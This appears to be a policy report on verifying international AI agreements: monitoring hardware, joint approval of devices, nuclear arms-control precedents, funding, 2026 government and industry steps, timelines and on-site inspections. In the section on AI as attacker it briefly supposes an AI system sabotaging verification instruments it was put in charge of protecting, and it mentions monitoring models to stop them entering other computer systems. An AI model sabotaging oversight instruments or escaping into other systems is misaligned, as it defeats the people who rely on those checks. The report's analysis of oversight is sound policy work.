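Much of the preparation for a retrofit can be done while the device is being developed. Governments can register chips and train technicians, and manufacturers can prepare production lines. Server makers can leave room and a connector for the device, which would shorten each installation. The trusted cluster needed to check declared work can also be built. The one-year installation time in the table assumes that all this is finished by the time the device is ready.

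Production and installation can overlap too, because technicians can start installing the first batch while factories make the rest. The slower of the two then determines the total time. If factories need 18 months to make the devices and technicians need 12 months to install them, the programme takes a little over 18 months instead of 30.

Attack testing is harder to bring forward. Testers can examine drawings and prototypes early, but they have to attack the finished device to find flaws in how its parts fit together. Fixing a flaw in the circuits requires new samples and another round of tests. A device that misses one new chip design can have to wait another one to two years for the next, so a three-month delay in development can delay coverage by more than a year.

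A manufacturer could save time by shipping chips with the instrument's circuits switched off and supplying the firmware later. This works if any remaining flaws are in the firmware. But if testers found a serious circuit flaw six months after the first shipments, all the chips sold in those six months would add to the uncovered stock. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the world's computing power increases by 58 per cent in six months.

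The two routes can also run side by side. If retrofits cover a share *r* of the old computing power, the uncovered share after *t* years is (1 − *r*)*g*^(−*t*). With half of the old computing power covered and 2.5-fold annual growth, new chips would bring coverage to 90 per cent in 1.8 years instead of 2.5. With 84 per cent covered, this would take about six months. Some of the covered machines would still have weaker protection than others, and a cheat would look for those.

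## How funding, law and mutual trust affect the dates

A device that is ready to install in late 2028 will not be installed if either government distrusts it. The verifier needs to confirm that the device reports accurately, which arms-control specialists call authentication. The prover, whose data centre will house the device, needs to confirm that it reveals no other information, which they call certification.

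Both sides have to trust the same device, but letting one side inspect it can give the other reason to doubt it. If American inspectors bring a network tap to a data centre in China, Chinese engineers will want to take it apart first to look for a hidden transmitter. After the engineers have had it to themselves for a week, the Americans can no longer be sure that it is the device they built.

### One device, two approvals

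The two sides could design the device together, so that each understands every part. But both governments would then have to approve each design choice, and the discussions could reveal secrets. If an engineer insists on shielding one particular wire, the other side could infer that her country knows how to read signals from it.

They could also publish the design and invite laboratories in other countries to search it for flaws. The laboratories would then have to review each corrected version. Openness also limits the choice of parts, because makers of the newest chips keep their designs secret. Engineers may have to start again with older, simpler chips.

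A published design does not prove that the factory followed it. To check, a laboratory removes a chip's layers one by one, photographs them and compares the pictures with the design. This destroys the chip, so nobody can examine the very chip that will go into use. Random selection gets round the problem:

1. The verifier delivers 200 identical devices to a storeroom that both sides guard.
2. Each side picks a secret number and gives the other a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which 100 devices the prover takes away. Neither side can steer the choice.
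3. The prover's laboratories take those 100 devices apart.
4. If they find nothing wrong, both sides seal the remaining 100 and escort them to the data centre.

If five of the 200 devices contained a transmitter, the chance that all five would be left out of the sample would be about 3 per cent. A single altered device would be missed half the time, and one leaking device in the right place may be enough to steal a model. The prover therefore also needs a physical limit on how much data can leave each device. Random selection works better when the prover builds the devices and the verifier takes the sample, because a prover hiding a large training run has to alter many devices. In both cases the factory has to make twice as many devices as the data centre needs, and the method fails if the laboratories don't recognise the flaw.

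Needing approval from both sides lengthens development, even when both act in good faith. Suppose each round of building and examining samples takes six months, and each side has a 70 per cent chance of approving the result. Satisfying one side would take about 9 months on average, and satisfying both would take about 12, because both would approve the same round only 49 per cent of the time.

Scher and Thiergart allow for this delay in their estimate for new chips, but Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 2 to 4 years for an added secure processor seems to cover mainly the engineering.

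### How long nuclear instruments took

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, while Khrushchev offered three. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

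Four later efforts give an idea of how long joint instruments take.

| Effort | Start | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Verification Experiment | Agreed December 1987 | Both test explosions measured by September 1988 | 9 months |
| X-ray inspection at Votkinsk | Treaty signed December 1987 | In use early 1990 | About 2 years |
| Trilateral Initiative | September 1996 | Ended in 2002, never put into use | 6 years |
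| Test-ban monitoring network | Treaty opened for signature September 1996 | About nine-tenths of 337 planned facilities certified | 30 years, unfinished |

The closest parallel to a device at a data centre's door is the X-ray machine at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the factory could keep assembling the permitted SS-25, which had a stage that looked like one in the banned SS-20. American inspectors arrived at the factory gate in July 1988. Their X-ray machine began operating only about a year and a half later, although X-ray imaging was an old technology. In March 1990 the Soviets sent out several missiles without letting the inspectors image them, because the two sides were still arguing about how to operate the machine.

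In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The experiment helped settle a dispute over how to check compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited explosions to 150 kilotons. The two countries had signed the treaty in 1974, and it came into force in December 1990. They took well over a decade to agree to the measurements, and then less than a year to organise them.

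The Trilateral Initiative faced the problem most like AI verification. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wanted inspectors to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon, without learning the weapon's design. Their specialists placed an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. The detector took a full measurement, but the inspector saw only whether plutonium was present, was weapons-grade and exceeded an agreed mass. The specialists built working prototypes, but the governments never put such a system into use.

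There are only four cases, and the two quick ones come from the last years of the Cold War, when both leaders wanted agreements, so two years is a fairly hopeful figure for a single instrument at a single site. If joint acceptance took that long and began only after engineers had finished a retrofit device, installation would start between the end of 2030 and the end of 2032, two years later than it otherwise would. Testing the device jointly during development could avoid much of this delay.

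A state can also practise inspections on its own. Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to find out whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton, who runs the hardware firm Amodo, proposes similar exercises in British data centres, as well as international experiments in 2027 modelled on the American-Soviet one.

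### What AI makes easier and harder

An information barrier for AI can consist largely of software. Harack notes that a human inspector may remember anything she sees, while a program can be written to keep only the agreed result. This makes one half of the joint approval much easier, though it still requires trust in the hardware that runs the program.

Instruments for AI are also easier to test. Nuclear specialists needed classified weapons, or good imitations, to test their detectors, whereas AI engineers can buy the same chips that the companies use and run public models on them, as researchers did in the experiments with power sensors.

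On the other hand, the world now has about 32 million AI chips, whereas the two superpowers destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Chips also change faster than missiles, which stay the same for decades. In the two years that the X-ray machine needed, Nvidia would have released one or two new chip designs, and each could require changes to an approved instrument.

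Daley worries most that AI keeps changing how much a measurement reveals. Suppose a government accepts power sensors in 2028. By 2030, better analysis might extract details of its models from the same recordings. The government would then ask for coarser readings. These would leave more uncertainty about compliance, which politicians in the other country would use to demand more access. Better detection can therefore reopen a settled agreement. Negotiators could reduce the risk by fixing each sensor's resolution in advance and requiring recordings to be deleted soon after the check, though deletion would make it harder to investigate an old suspicion.

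Some nuclear agreements also rested on parity, with each side able to destroy the other. A country that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance has no comparable reason to accept limits. Daley thinks monitoring is most plausible when neither side is sure that a lead would last. In his example, the two states would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint secretariat check the declarations. This is a smaller commitment than a ceiling on capability, but they would still need most of the same instruments.

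Such a secretariat does not exist, and creating one would also take time. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) compared 24 of the nuclear agency's tools with possible AI versions. She rated a shared database of public information as highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She gave inventories of the hardware in each data centre a low rating because they require a central body with the power to demand them. If governments decide early enough, they could set up such a body while engineers build the instruments.

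### Fifteen engineers

Milton estimated in August 2026 that about 15 full-time engineers worldwide were working on AI verification. He counted fewer than a dozen projects, and fewer than three with more than five full-time staff. He also estimated that the world had spent less than £15 million, and possibly only £5 million to £10 million, on technical research into verification for international agreements.

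Milton gains from a low count because he wants the British government to fund this work, and he admits that he is "talking our own book". His figures also leave out much of the commercial work on secure chips. They are still plausible, given that the FlexHEG projects received only about $4 million in 2024.

A staff of 15 is too small to meet the published ranges. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the main parts of a retrofitted secure processor would take 42 to 92 person-years. If all 15 engineers worked on nothing else, they would need about 3 to 6 years for those parts, and more time to put them together and test the result by attacking it.

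If the number of engineers doubled every year from August 2026, the field would also take until the spring of 2030 to pass the 200 experts that Scher and Thiergart had in mind. A faster programme would have to borrow people from chip firms, cloud companies and security agencies. Borrowing matters most for attack tests, which Milton expects to need the skills of a state's own hackers and defenders, whom a small company cannot hire.

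Funding is the easier part. Milton thinks a £10 million project would be enough to put Britain in the lead. He would place it in the AI Security Institute, a government body that already tests models for dangerous abilities and can call on national cyber-security experts. Before funding anything, the institute could review existing pilots as an outsider and test them by trying to disguise training as inference. He also suggests joint grants with ARIA, a British research funding agency that runs a programme on safeguarded AI.

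These were proposals in August. Existing government involvement is modest, the clearest case being the government-funded team that attacks Lucid Computing's test racks.

The engineers also have no customer telling them what to build. Amodo asks companies and governments which claims matter most, for example that certain chips run only inference, or that they serve a model that has passed agreed tests. Some tools can verify several claims, but others are useful for only one. A government could save the engineers time at almost no cost by choosing which claims it wants verified.

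China's part is even smaller. About 40 people interested in verification met for a workshop in Berkeley and found that China had essentially no research community working on verification for treaties. Joint design needs engineers on both sides who know the subject, so an American or British programme could finish its device and then have to wait for Chinese specialists to learn enough to examine it. Inviting them to early experiments would shorten this wait. It would also show them how the instruments work, but that matters little if the designs will be public anyway.

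### Mixed incentives

A laboratory that wants everyone to slow down still has reason not to go first. If two rival laboratories both slow down, both gain time to make their models safer, but if only one does, it loses ground to the other. According to Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, it would lose customers, investors and its best researchers. Each therefore carries on, even if both would prefer to slow down together. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

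Instruments could make each laboratory more willing to slow down by showing it that the others have slowed down too. Fortune (2026) reports that the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. But the laboratories would have to let the instruments in, which could expose their secrets, and the one in front would give up the most. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that investors have made the most expensive infrastructure bet in history on AI, so a slowdown would also hurt people who have no say in it.

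Paying for research is a much smaller commitment than slowing down, and any large laboratory could afford to double the world's spending on verification alone. Milton says that Anthropic and OpenAI have both expressed interest, and Anthropic has since released FlashProve. He attributes the low spending to a bystander effect, in which everyone waits for someone else to start. Some companies might also prefer not to have the instrument, because without it they can keep saying that a verified slowdown is impossible.

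Chip makers have more reason to offer a proof of location than an instrument that measures how much their chips compute. A proof of location can keep export markets open, which is presumably why Nvidia built one and now requires it of some customers. An instrument that measures computing may slow the chips, gives foreign buyers another reason to fear a backdoor, and would make a limit on computing easier to enforce, which could reduce sales. The CNAS proposal to trade security features for market access works only while governments restrict exports and buyers have few other suppliers.

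Ordinary customers could pay for part of the work. Harack expects companies to buy verification because a single system could show that they comply with their own standards, domestic law and international agreements. Customers could also use it to check which model is answering them and whether the provider keeps their data. These buyers will probably pay for attestation and proofs of inference, but they have little use for a device that can survive years in the hands of a hostile state, so governments would have to pay for that.

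### What governments and companies did in 2026

Public demand for the instruments grew in the summer. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

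In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace worldwide, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Amodei's plan had three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company can see models before release and ask about training plans, so they can provide assurance long before new hardware exists. But they depend on the company's cooperation, and the Chinese government would be unlikely to trust evaluators invited by an American company.

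On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump, which Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes in detail. Each company is to have controls on its models, an internal team that tests the controls, an external auditor and a board committee that oversees both. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It assigns no agency to supervise it and does not specify the auditors or the technical standards they will apply.

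The signatories met administration officials again on 3 December. According to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They are also to publish a timetable by the end of December for technical controls that monitor their models, partly to stop the models from entering other computer systems in unexpected ways.

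A company uses these controls to monitor its own models for its own benefit. They do not measure how much computing the company uses or prove anything to a rival state. But the auditors could become the first regular customers for verification tools. To confirm that the deployed model is the one that was tested, an auditor would need to compare hashes, as a treaty inspector would, but with weaker protection against tampering. The timetable will show whether the companies plan anything like this.

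At the end of September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which Washington calls "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical apart from that name. Before the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Of these items, testing is the closest to verification, because comparing how they test models would be a small step towards agreeing on a test.

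Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that they did not put this in a written statement. Even a written promise would be extremely hard to verify, because it concerns what officers do with a machine's advice. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, but they still disagreed about export controls on AI chips.

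The US government was tightening those controls at the same time. Under an interim rule that the administration was preparing in November, foreign data centres would need a licence if they could provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. A site that small would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule would also cover sites much smaller than those that matter most for a treaty. Operators would have to check who owns and controls their customers, which they can do with documents. The licence applications could give the US government a useful list of foreign sites, but no measurements of what the chips do.

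As reported, none of these steps funds an instrument that measures computing, or requires anyone to install one. The closest to a legal requirement is the Chip Security Act, a bill on the location of exported chips that was still before Congress in early December. So for most instruments, the serious effort that the published estimates assume has not begun.

### Objections to a large effort

Some people doubt that the instruments would have a worthwhile use. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS report, and Saif Khan are unsure whether the benefits of pacing AI outweigh the costs. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues worry especially that governments would regulate badly or build a system that concentrates power in a few companies. They still recommend faster work on verification, because they want measures that cost little if the danger turns out to be small.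 Research costing tens of millions of dollars easily meets that standard. Fitting devices to millions of servers would be harder to justify before the parties have agreed on a rule.

Another objection is that no treaty will follow. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI and interviewed arms-control negotiators, call a treaty a non-starter in Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. Two-thirds of the US Senate would have to approve it, and Trump has declared his opposition to any "globalist regulation" of AI. But the brothers expect a deadly accident to push Trump and Xi into an emergency agreement, and they warn that the technology to check China's compliance does not exist today. A direct agreement between the leaders would not need Senate approval, though a later president could drop it more easily. The shorter an agreement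 is likely to last, the less sense it makes to wait years for a perfect device.

Critics also say that states would refuse any instrument that leaks their secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* reports this argument and disputes it. Both sides have a point, because whether states would refuse depends on what they are willing to give up. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, suggests that a pause agreed today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. An idle data centre has few secrets to leak, and a power meter can show that it is idle. But its owner loses all the permitted work, which is most of what the chips do. Better instruments would let the data centres run again under supervision, so their value depends on how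 much governments want to keep the chips working during a pause.

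## Whether the instruments will be ready when they are wanted

If governments ever want a verified pause, they will probably want it around the time AI systems begin to do AI research themselves. Predictions for that point cluster around 2028, though some experts don't expect AI to outdo people at nearly all desk work until around 2050.

### Deadlines from 2028 to 2050

The earliest date is from OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. A company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast, but some independent forecasters expect something similar almost as soon. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software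 engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's timelines have since shortened slightly again.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a much more demanding milestone. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median forecast is 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The forecasts conflict less than the 22-year gap suggests, because AI could replace programmers in 2028 and still fall short of good lawyers and doctors for many years.

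When the instruments are needed depends on the agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop AI development before AI can automate AI research, so they would need instruments by about 2028. The table assumes serious work starts in December 2026.

| Instrument | Lead time | Ready by mid-2028? | Latest safe start for 2050 |
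|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and counts on site | Under 1 year | Yes | 2049 |
| Bandwidth limits between groups of chips | 1–2 years | Perhaps | 2048 |
| Power and network sensors | 1–3 years | Only if work goes quickly | 2047 |
| Tamper-evident boxes | 1–3 years | Only if work goes quickly | 2047 |
| Trusted cluster | 1–6 years | Only a simple version | 2044 |
| Secure processor added to existing servers | 3–5 years with installation | No | 2045 |
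| New chips with built-in instruments | 5.5–8 years with rollout | No | 2042 |

OpenAI's date is only about three months before mid-2028, so it hardly changes the answers. If the two sides also need two years to jointly accept a device, only the registry and the counts are likely to be ready by either date.

The experts' median of 2050 for AGI leaves time to develop all the instruments, but it is a poor reason to wait. If AGI arrives this century, they see an even chance that it comes before 2050. A government that started developing new chips in 2042 could easily be too late.

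The AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario lies between these cases, with an agreement in 2029 and a pause in 2035. If work on the instruments started only with the agreement, added processors could be in place between 2032 and 2034. New chips would be ready between mid-2034 and 2037, which would probably be too late for the start of the pause.

### Falling compute needs

An instrument that is ready in time may not stay useful for long. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold every year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

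This weakens the rule that the meter is used to enforce, even though the meter remains as accurate as before. Suppose inspectors can tolerate 5,000 missing chips today, because fewer could not train a prohibited model in the time available. Four years later, about 60 chips could do the same work, so a registry that was good enough at first would miss far too many.

Finding hidden sites by their power use gets harder even faster, because the work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. Training that needs 7.5 megawatts today would need about 330 kilowatts in two years and 14 kilowatts in four.

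However, developers with the most chips also benefit from better algorithms, so they will probably still have the most capable models. Inspectors can therefore keep concentrating on large data centres if a rule covers only the leading models, but they will have to monitor smaller and smaller data centres if it covers every model above a fixed level of danger.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues respond by proposing very low limits. They would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took, and require approval above 10²² FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored buildings. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But if efficiency triples every year, then after 18 months the same chips could match today's 10²⁴-FLOP models in a year of training.

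Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. Power meters can't detect such research, so inspectors would depend heavily on interviews and whistleblowers. The restrictions, if they worked, would slow progress, as would a shortage of chips for experiments. AI that automates research could speed it up, so the threefold rate is only a rough guide to how long an agreement could last.

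Developers can also reuse existing models. Ansari notes that fine-tuning a finished model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train it originally. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The developer could keep a larger model that exceeds the limit secret and sell a smaller one that stays below it. If an agreement begins later, cheats will have more capable models to start from.

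### Ansari's closing window

Ansari argues that hardware governance is possible only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, because governments can then require those companies to build the instruments in. This period ends in about 2032 in his pessimistic scenario and about 2036 in his optimistic one. He compares these dates with the CNAS estimate of 5.5 to 8 years for development and deployment, and concludes that they leave almost no margin for delay.

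His arithmetic is broadly right. Depending on how long the work takes, it would have had to begin between early 2024 and mid-2026 to finish by the start of 2032, so it is probably too late to meet that date. To finish by the start of 2036, it must begin between early 2028 and mid-2030. A start in December 2026 would leave at least a year to spare in the optimistic scenario.

The closing dates are much less certain than the comparison suggests. The experts Ansari cites disagree about China, the country most likely to end the concentration of chip manufacturing. One describes its chip manufacturing as "generations behind" in key segments, another reports that Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs, and a third thinks self-sufficiency is years if not decades away. In 2023, the year Ansari describes, only Samsung and Intel competed with the Taiwanese firm TSMC at the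 leading edge. Epoch AI found in 2026 that TSMC still makes nearly all leading AI chips, so the window has narrowed little since 2023. The window would probably close gradually, with coverage falling as manufacturers outside the scheme took a larger share of production.

If China joined a treaty, its factories would install the instruments by agreement, and foreign control of the supply chain would matter less. Each additional country that learned to make advanced chips would still add another government that has to agree and more factories for inspectors to visit. Ansari's argument applies mainly to functions inside new chips, since inspectors can install sensors and cameras without the chipmakers' help.

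Governments that act during the window may also shorten it. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's own chip development. Requiring monitoring hardware in exported chips could have a similar effect, since it gives buyers another reason to want chips without that hardware.

### AI as engineer and attacker

If automated researchers arrive in 2028, they could also work on verification. A field with about 15 engineers would benefit greatly from thousands of AI systems that can do engineering work.

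Automated researchers would help most with software, circuit designs and mathematical proofs, because they could write and test many versions at once. Proofs are especially useful between rivals because a small program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so neither side has to trust the AI that wrote it. Both sides would still have to agree that the theorem describes the real system. Scher and Thiergart also expect automated researchers to help testers find a model's hidden abilities.

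AI cannot easily speed up the physical and political steps. Factories need time to make chips, technicians have to open servers, and governments have to agree. Suppose a secure processor for existing servers takes three years to develop, with half of that for design and software and half for making physical samples and attacking them. Joint acceptance takes another two years and installation one, for a total of six. If AI made the design and software work ten times faster, the total would fall to about 4.7 years, and it would still be 4.5 years if that work took no time.

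The same AI systems would also speed up AI development, which would bring the deadline closer. Scher and Thiergart consider a future in which decades of technical progress happen within months. Jointly accepting and installing the instruments would then take far too long, so governments would need to have finished both beforehand. This favours installing simple devices early and leaving as much as possible to software that can be updated later.

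More capable AI would help attackers as well. Scher and Thiergart cite a definition in which the most serious attacks on a data centre today are comparable to 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Few organisations can mount such an attack. With AI as capable as human experts, a state might put the equivalent of 100,000 people on one operation.

Defenders would have similar help and can correct a program within days, but a flaw in the circuits of a sealed device remains until technicians have replaced every copy. Advanced AI might also break today's encryption, perhaps by developing quantum computers, or find a way to make chips outside the monitored factories. An AI system put in charge of protecting the instruments might sabotage them if its goals differed from its owners' goals.

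Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to design instruments now that could withstand superintelligent AI. If they are right, today's designs will be useful mainly for keeping AI below that level, and the instruments would have to be in place before AI reaches it.

### Inspectors instead of new technology

Governments that need an agreement sooner can use inspectors in place of much of the missing technology. Inspectors can count the chips instead of relying on secure location checks, and read the code instead of relying on a FlexHEG. The table gives the likely costs and Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimates, which assume strong political will.

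| Method | 2024 estimate | What it exposes | Computing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Under 1 year | Number and type of chips | Almost none |
| Cameras on the chips | Possible immediately with access | Layout and cabling | Almost none |
| Jointly monitored gates | Under 2 years | Deliveries and removals | Almost none |
| Inspectors reading code | 1–2 years | Algorithms, perhaps whole models | Little |
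| Unplugging chips | No new technology needed | Very little | All of it |

If the chips keep running, code review is the most informative of these methods, but it also exposes the most secrets. Scher and Thiergart expect that governments may come to guard AI code as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. They suggest having a neutral party review the code, or having inspectors live on site and limiting their contact with their home country.

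Baker and colleagues would add a method from nuclear inspections. Inspectors would compare each data centre with its building plans to check for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. They could also trace hidden sites through the suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment. But they might still miss a well-guarded site, such as one under water.

The proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) predicts that states would locate the large sites within days or weeks, because a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide. Owners could keep their chips where they are, under monitoring. But small clusters are much harder to find, according to the proposal, and 16 H100s cost only about $500,000 in mid-2025.

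Staffing the sites would be a larger job. Keeping one post occupied day and night takes about five people, allowing for shifts and leave. Ten such posts at each of the 86 data-centre sites catalogued by Epoch AI would need 4,300 inspectors, and those sites hold only about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Inspections could begin almost at once, but covering most of the world's chips would take longer.

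### Chips verifiably unplugged

A state that will not let anyone read its code can instead switch off its chips. The operator disconnects the data centre from its main and backup power supplies. Inspectors then read the electricity meter, check the on-site generators and perhaps use thermal imaging to confirm that nothing inside is giving off heat.

A shutdown is harder if the building also houses ordinary computers that hospitals or banks depend on. In that case, the operator can unplug only the AI servers, and cameras can confirm that they stay unplugged. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the operator could even take the chips out of their racks and stack them on a table, since the chips cannot run without power, cooling and network equipment. Keeping AI chips in separate buildings would make a shutdown simpler, but moving them might cause more trouble than monitoring the mixed site.

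An owner could put the chips back, perhaps within days, so the cameras and some of the inspectors would have to stay. They would alert the other side to a restart but could not prevent it.

The main cost of a shutdown is lost computing. Writing off an H100 over five years comes to $14 a day, as given earlier. At that rate, leaving all 32 million of the world's AI chips idle would waste about $450 million a day, or more than $160 billion a year, before counting lost revenue. A shutdown of a few weeks would be expensive but possible, and could give governments time to send inspectors. A shutdown until new secure chips were ready would last years, so there would be strong pressure to end it early.

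The parties could also combine the methods. They could leave running the chips whose use inspectors can check and unplug the others.

### Whether states would allow the access

Scher and colleagues believe that their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Secure functions in the chips would later make it possible to permit more work with fewer inspections. The *Summary* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, also describes inspections as possible "almost immediately".

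This is convincing for declared chips, because counting, guarding and unplugging them requires no scientific advance. It is less convincing for undeclared chips, which the full text of the agreement calls a significant challenge. The two documents do not independently confirm Scher and Thiergart's report, since one summarises it and Scher co-wrote the other.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist, that inspections could leak secrets and that the United States would give up its lead. They accept the risk of leaks and the loss of the lead because they think superintelligence could kill everyone. A government that considers this very unlikely would have little reason to accept either.

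President Trump's remarks after his September meeting with Xi suggest that he would refuse inspectors. He said of AI that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was talking about cooperation with China in general, so this is only indirect evidence. But the two governments have been slow to take even much smaller steps. Their channel for reporting AI incidents was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

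Earlier negotiations also give reason for doubt. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control during the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence instead. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. AI companies would have similar fears, especially since an AI model is easier to copy than a drug factory.

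Such refusals can change with circumstances. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and in 1988 it let American inspectors live beside one of its missile factories. A serious AI accident, or new doubts about who is ahead, could change governments' minds much faster. Waiting for better technology would not remove the objection, since Ansari expects many states to see remotely controlled chips as a threat to their sovereignty.

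Governments can also accept some kinds of access and refuse others. A state could allow chip counts and cameras but refuse code review, and instead unplug enough chips to reassure the other side. It would then have to decide how much computing power to give up to protect its secrets.
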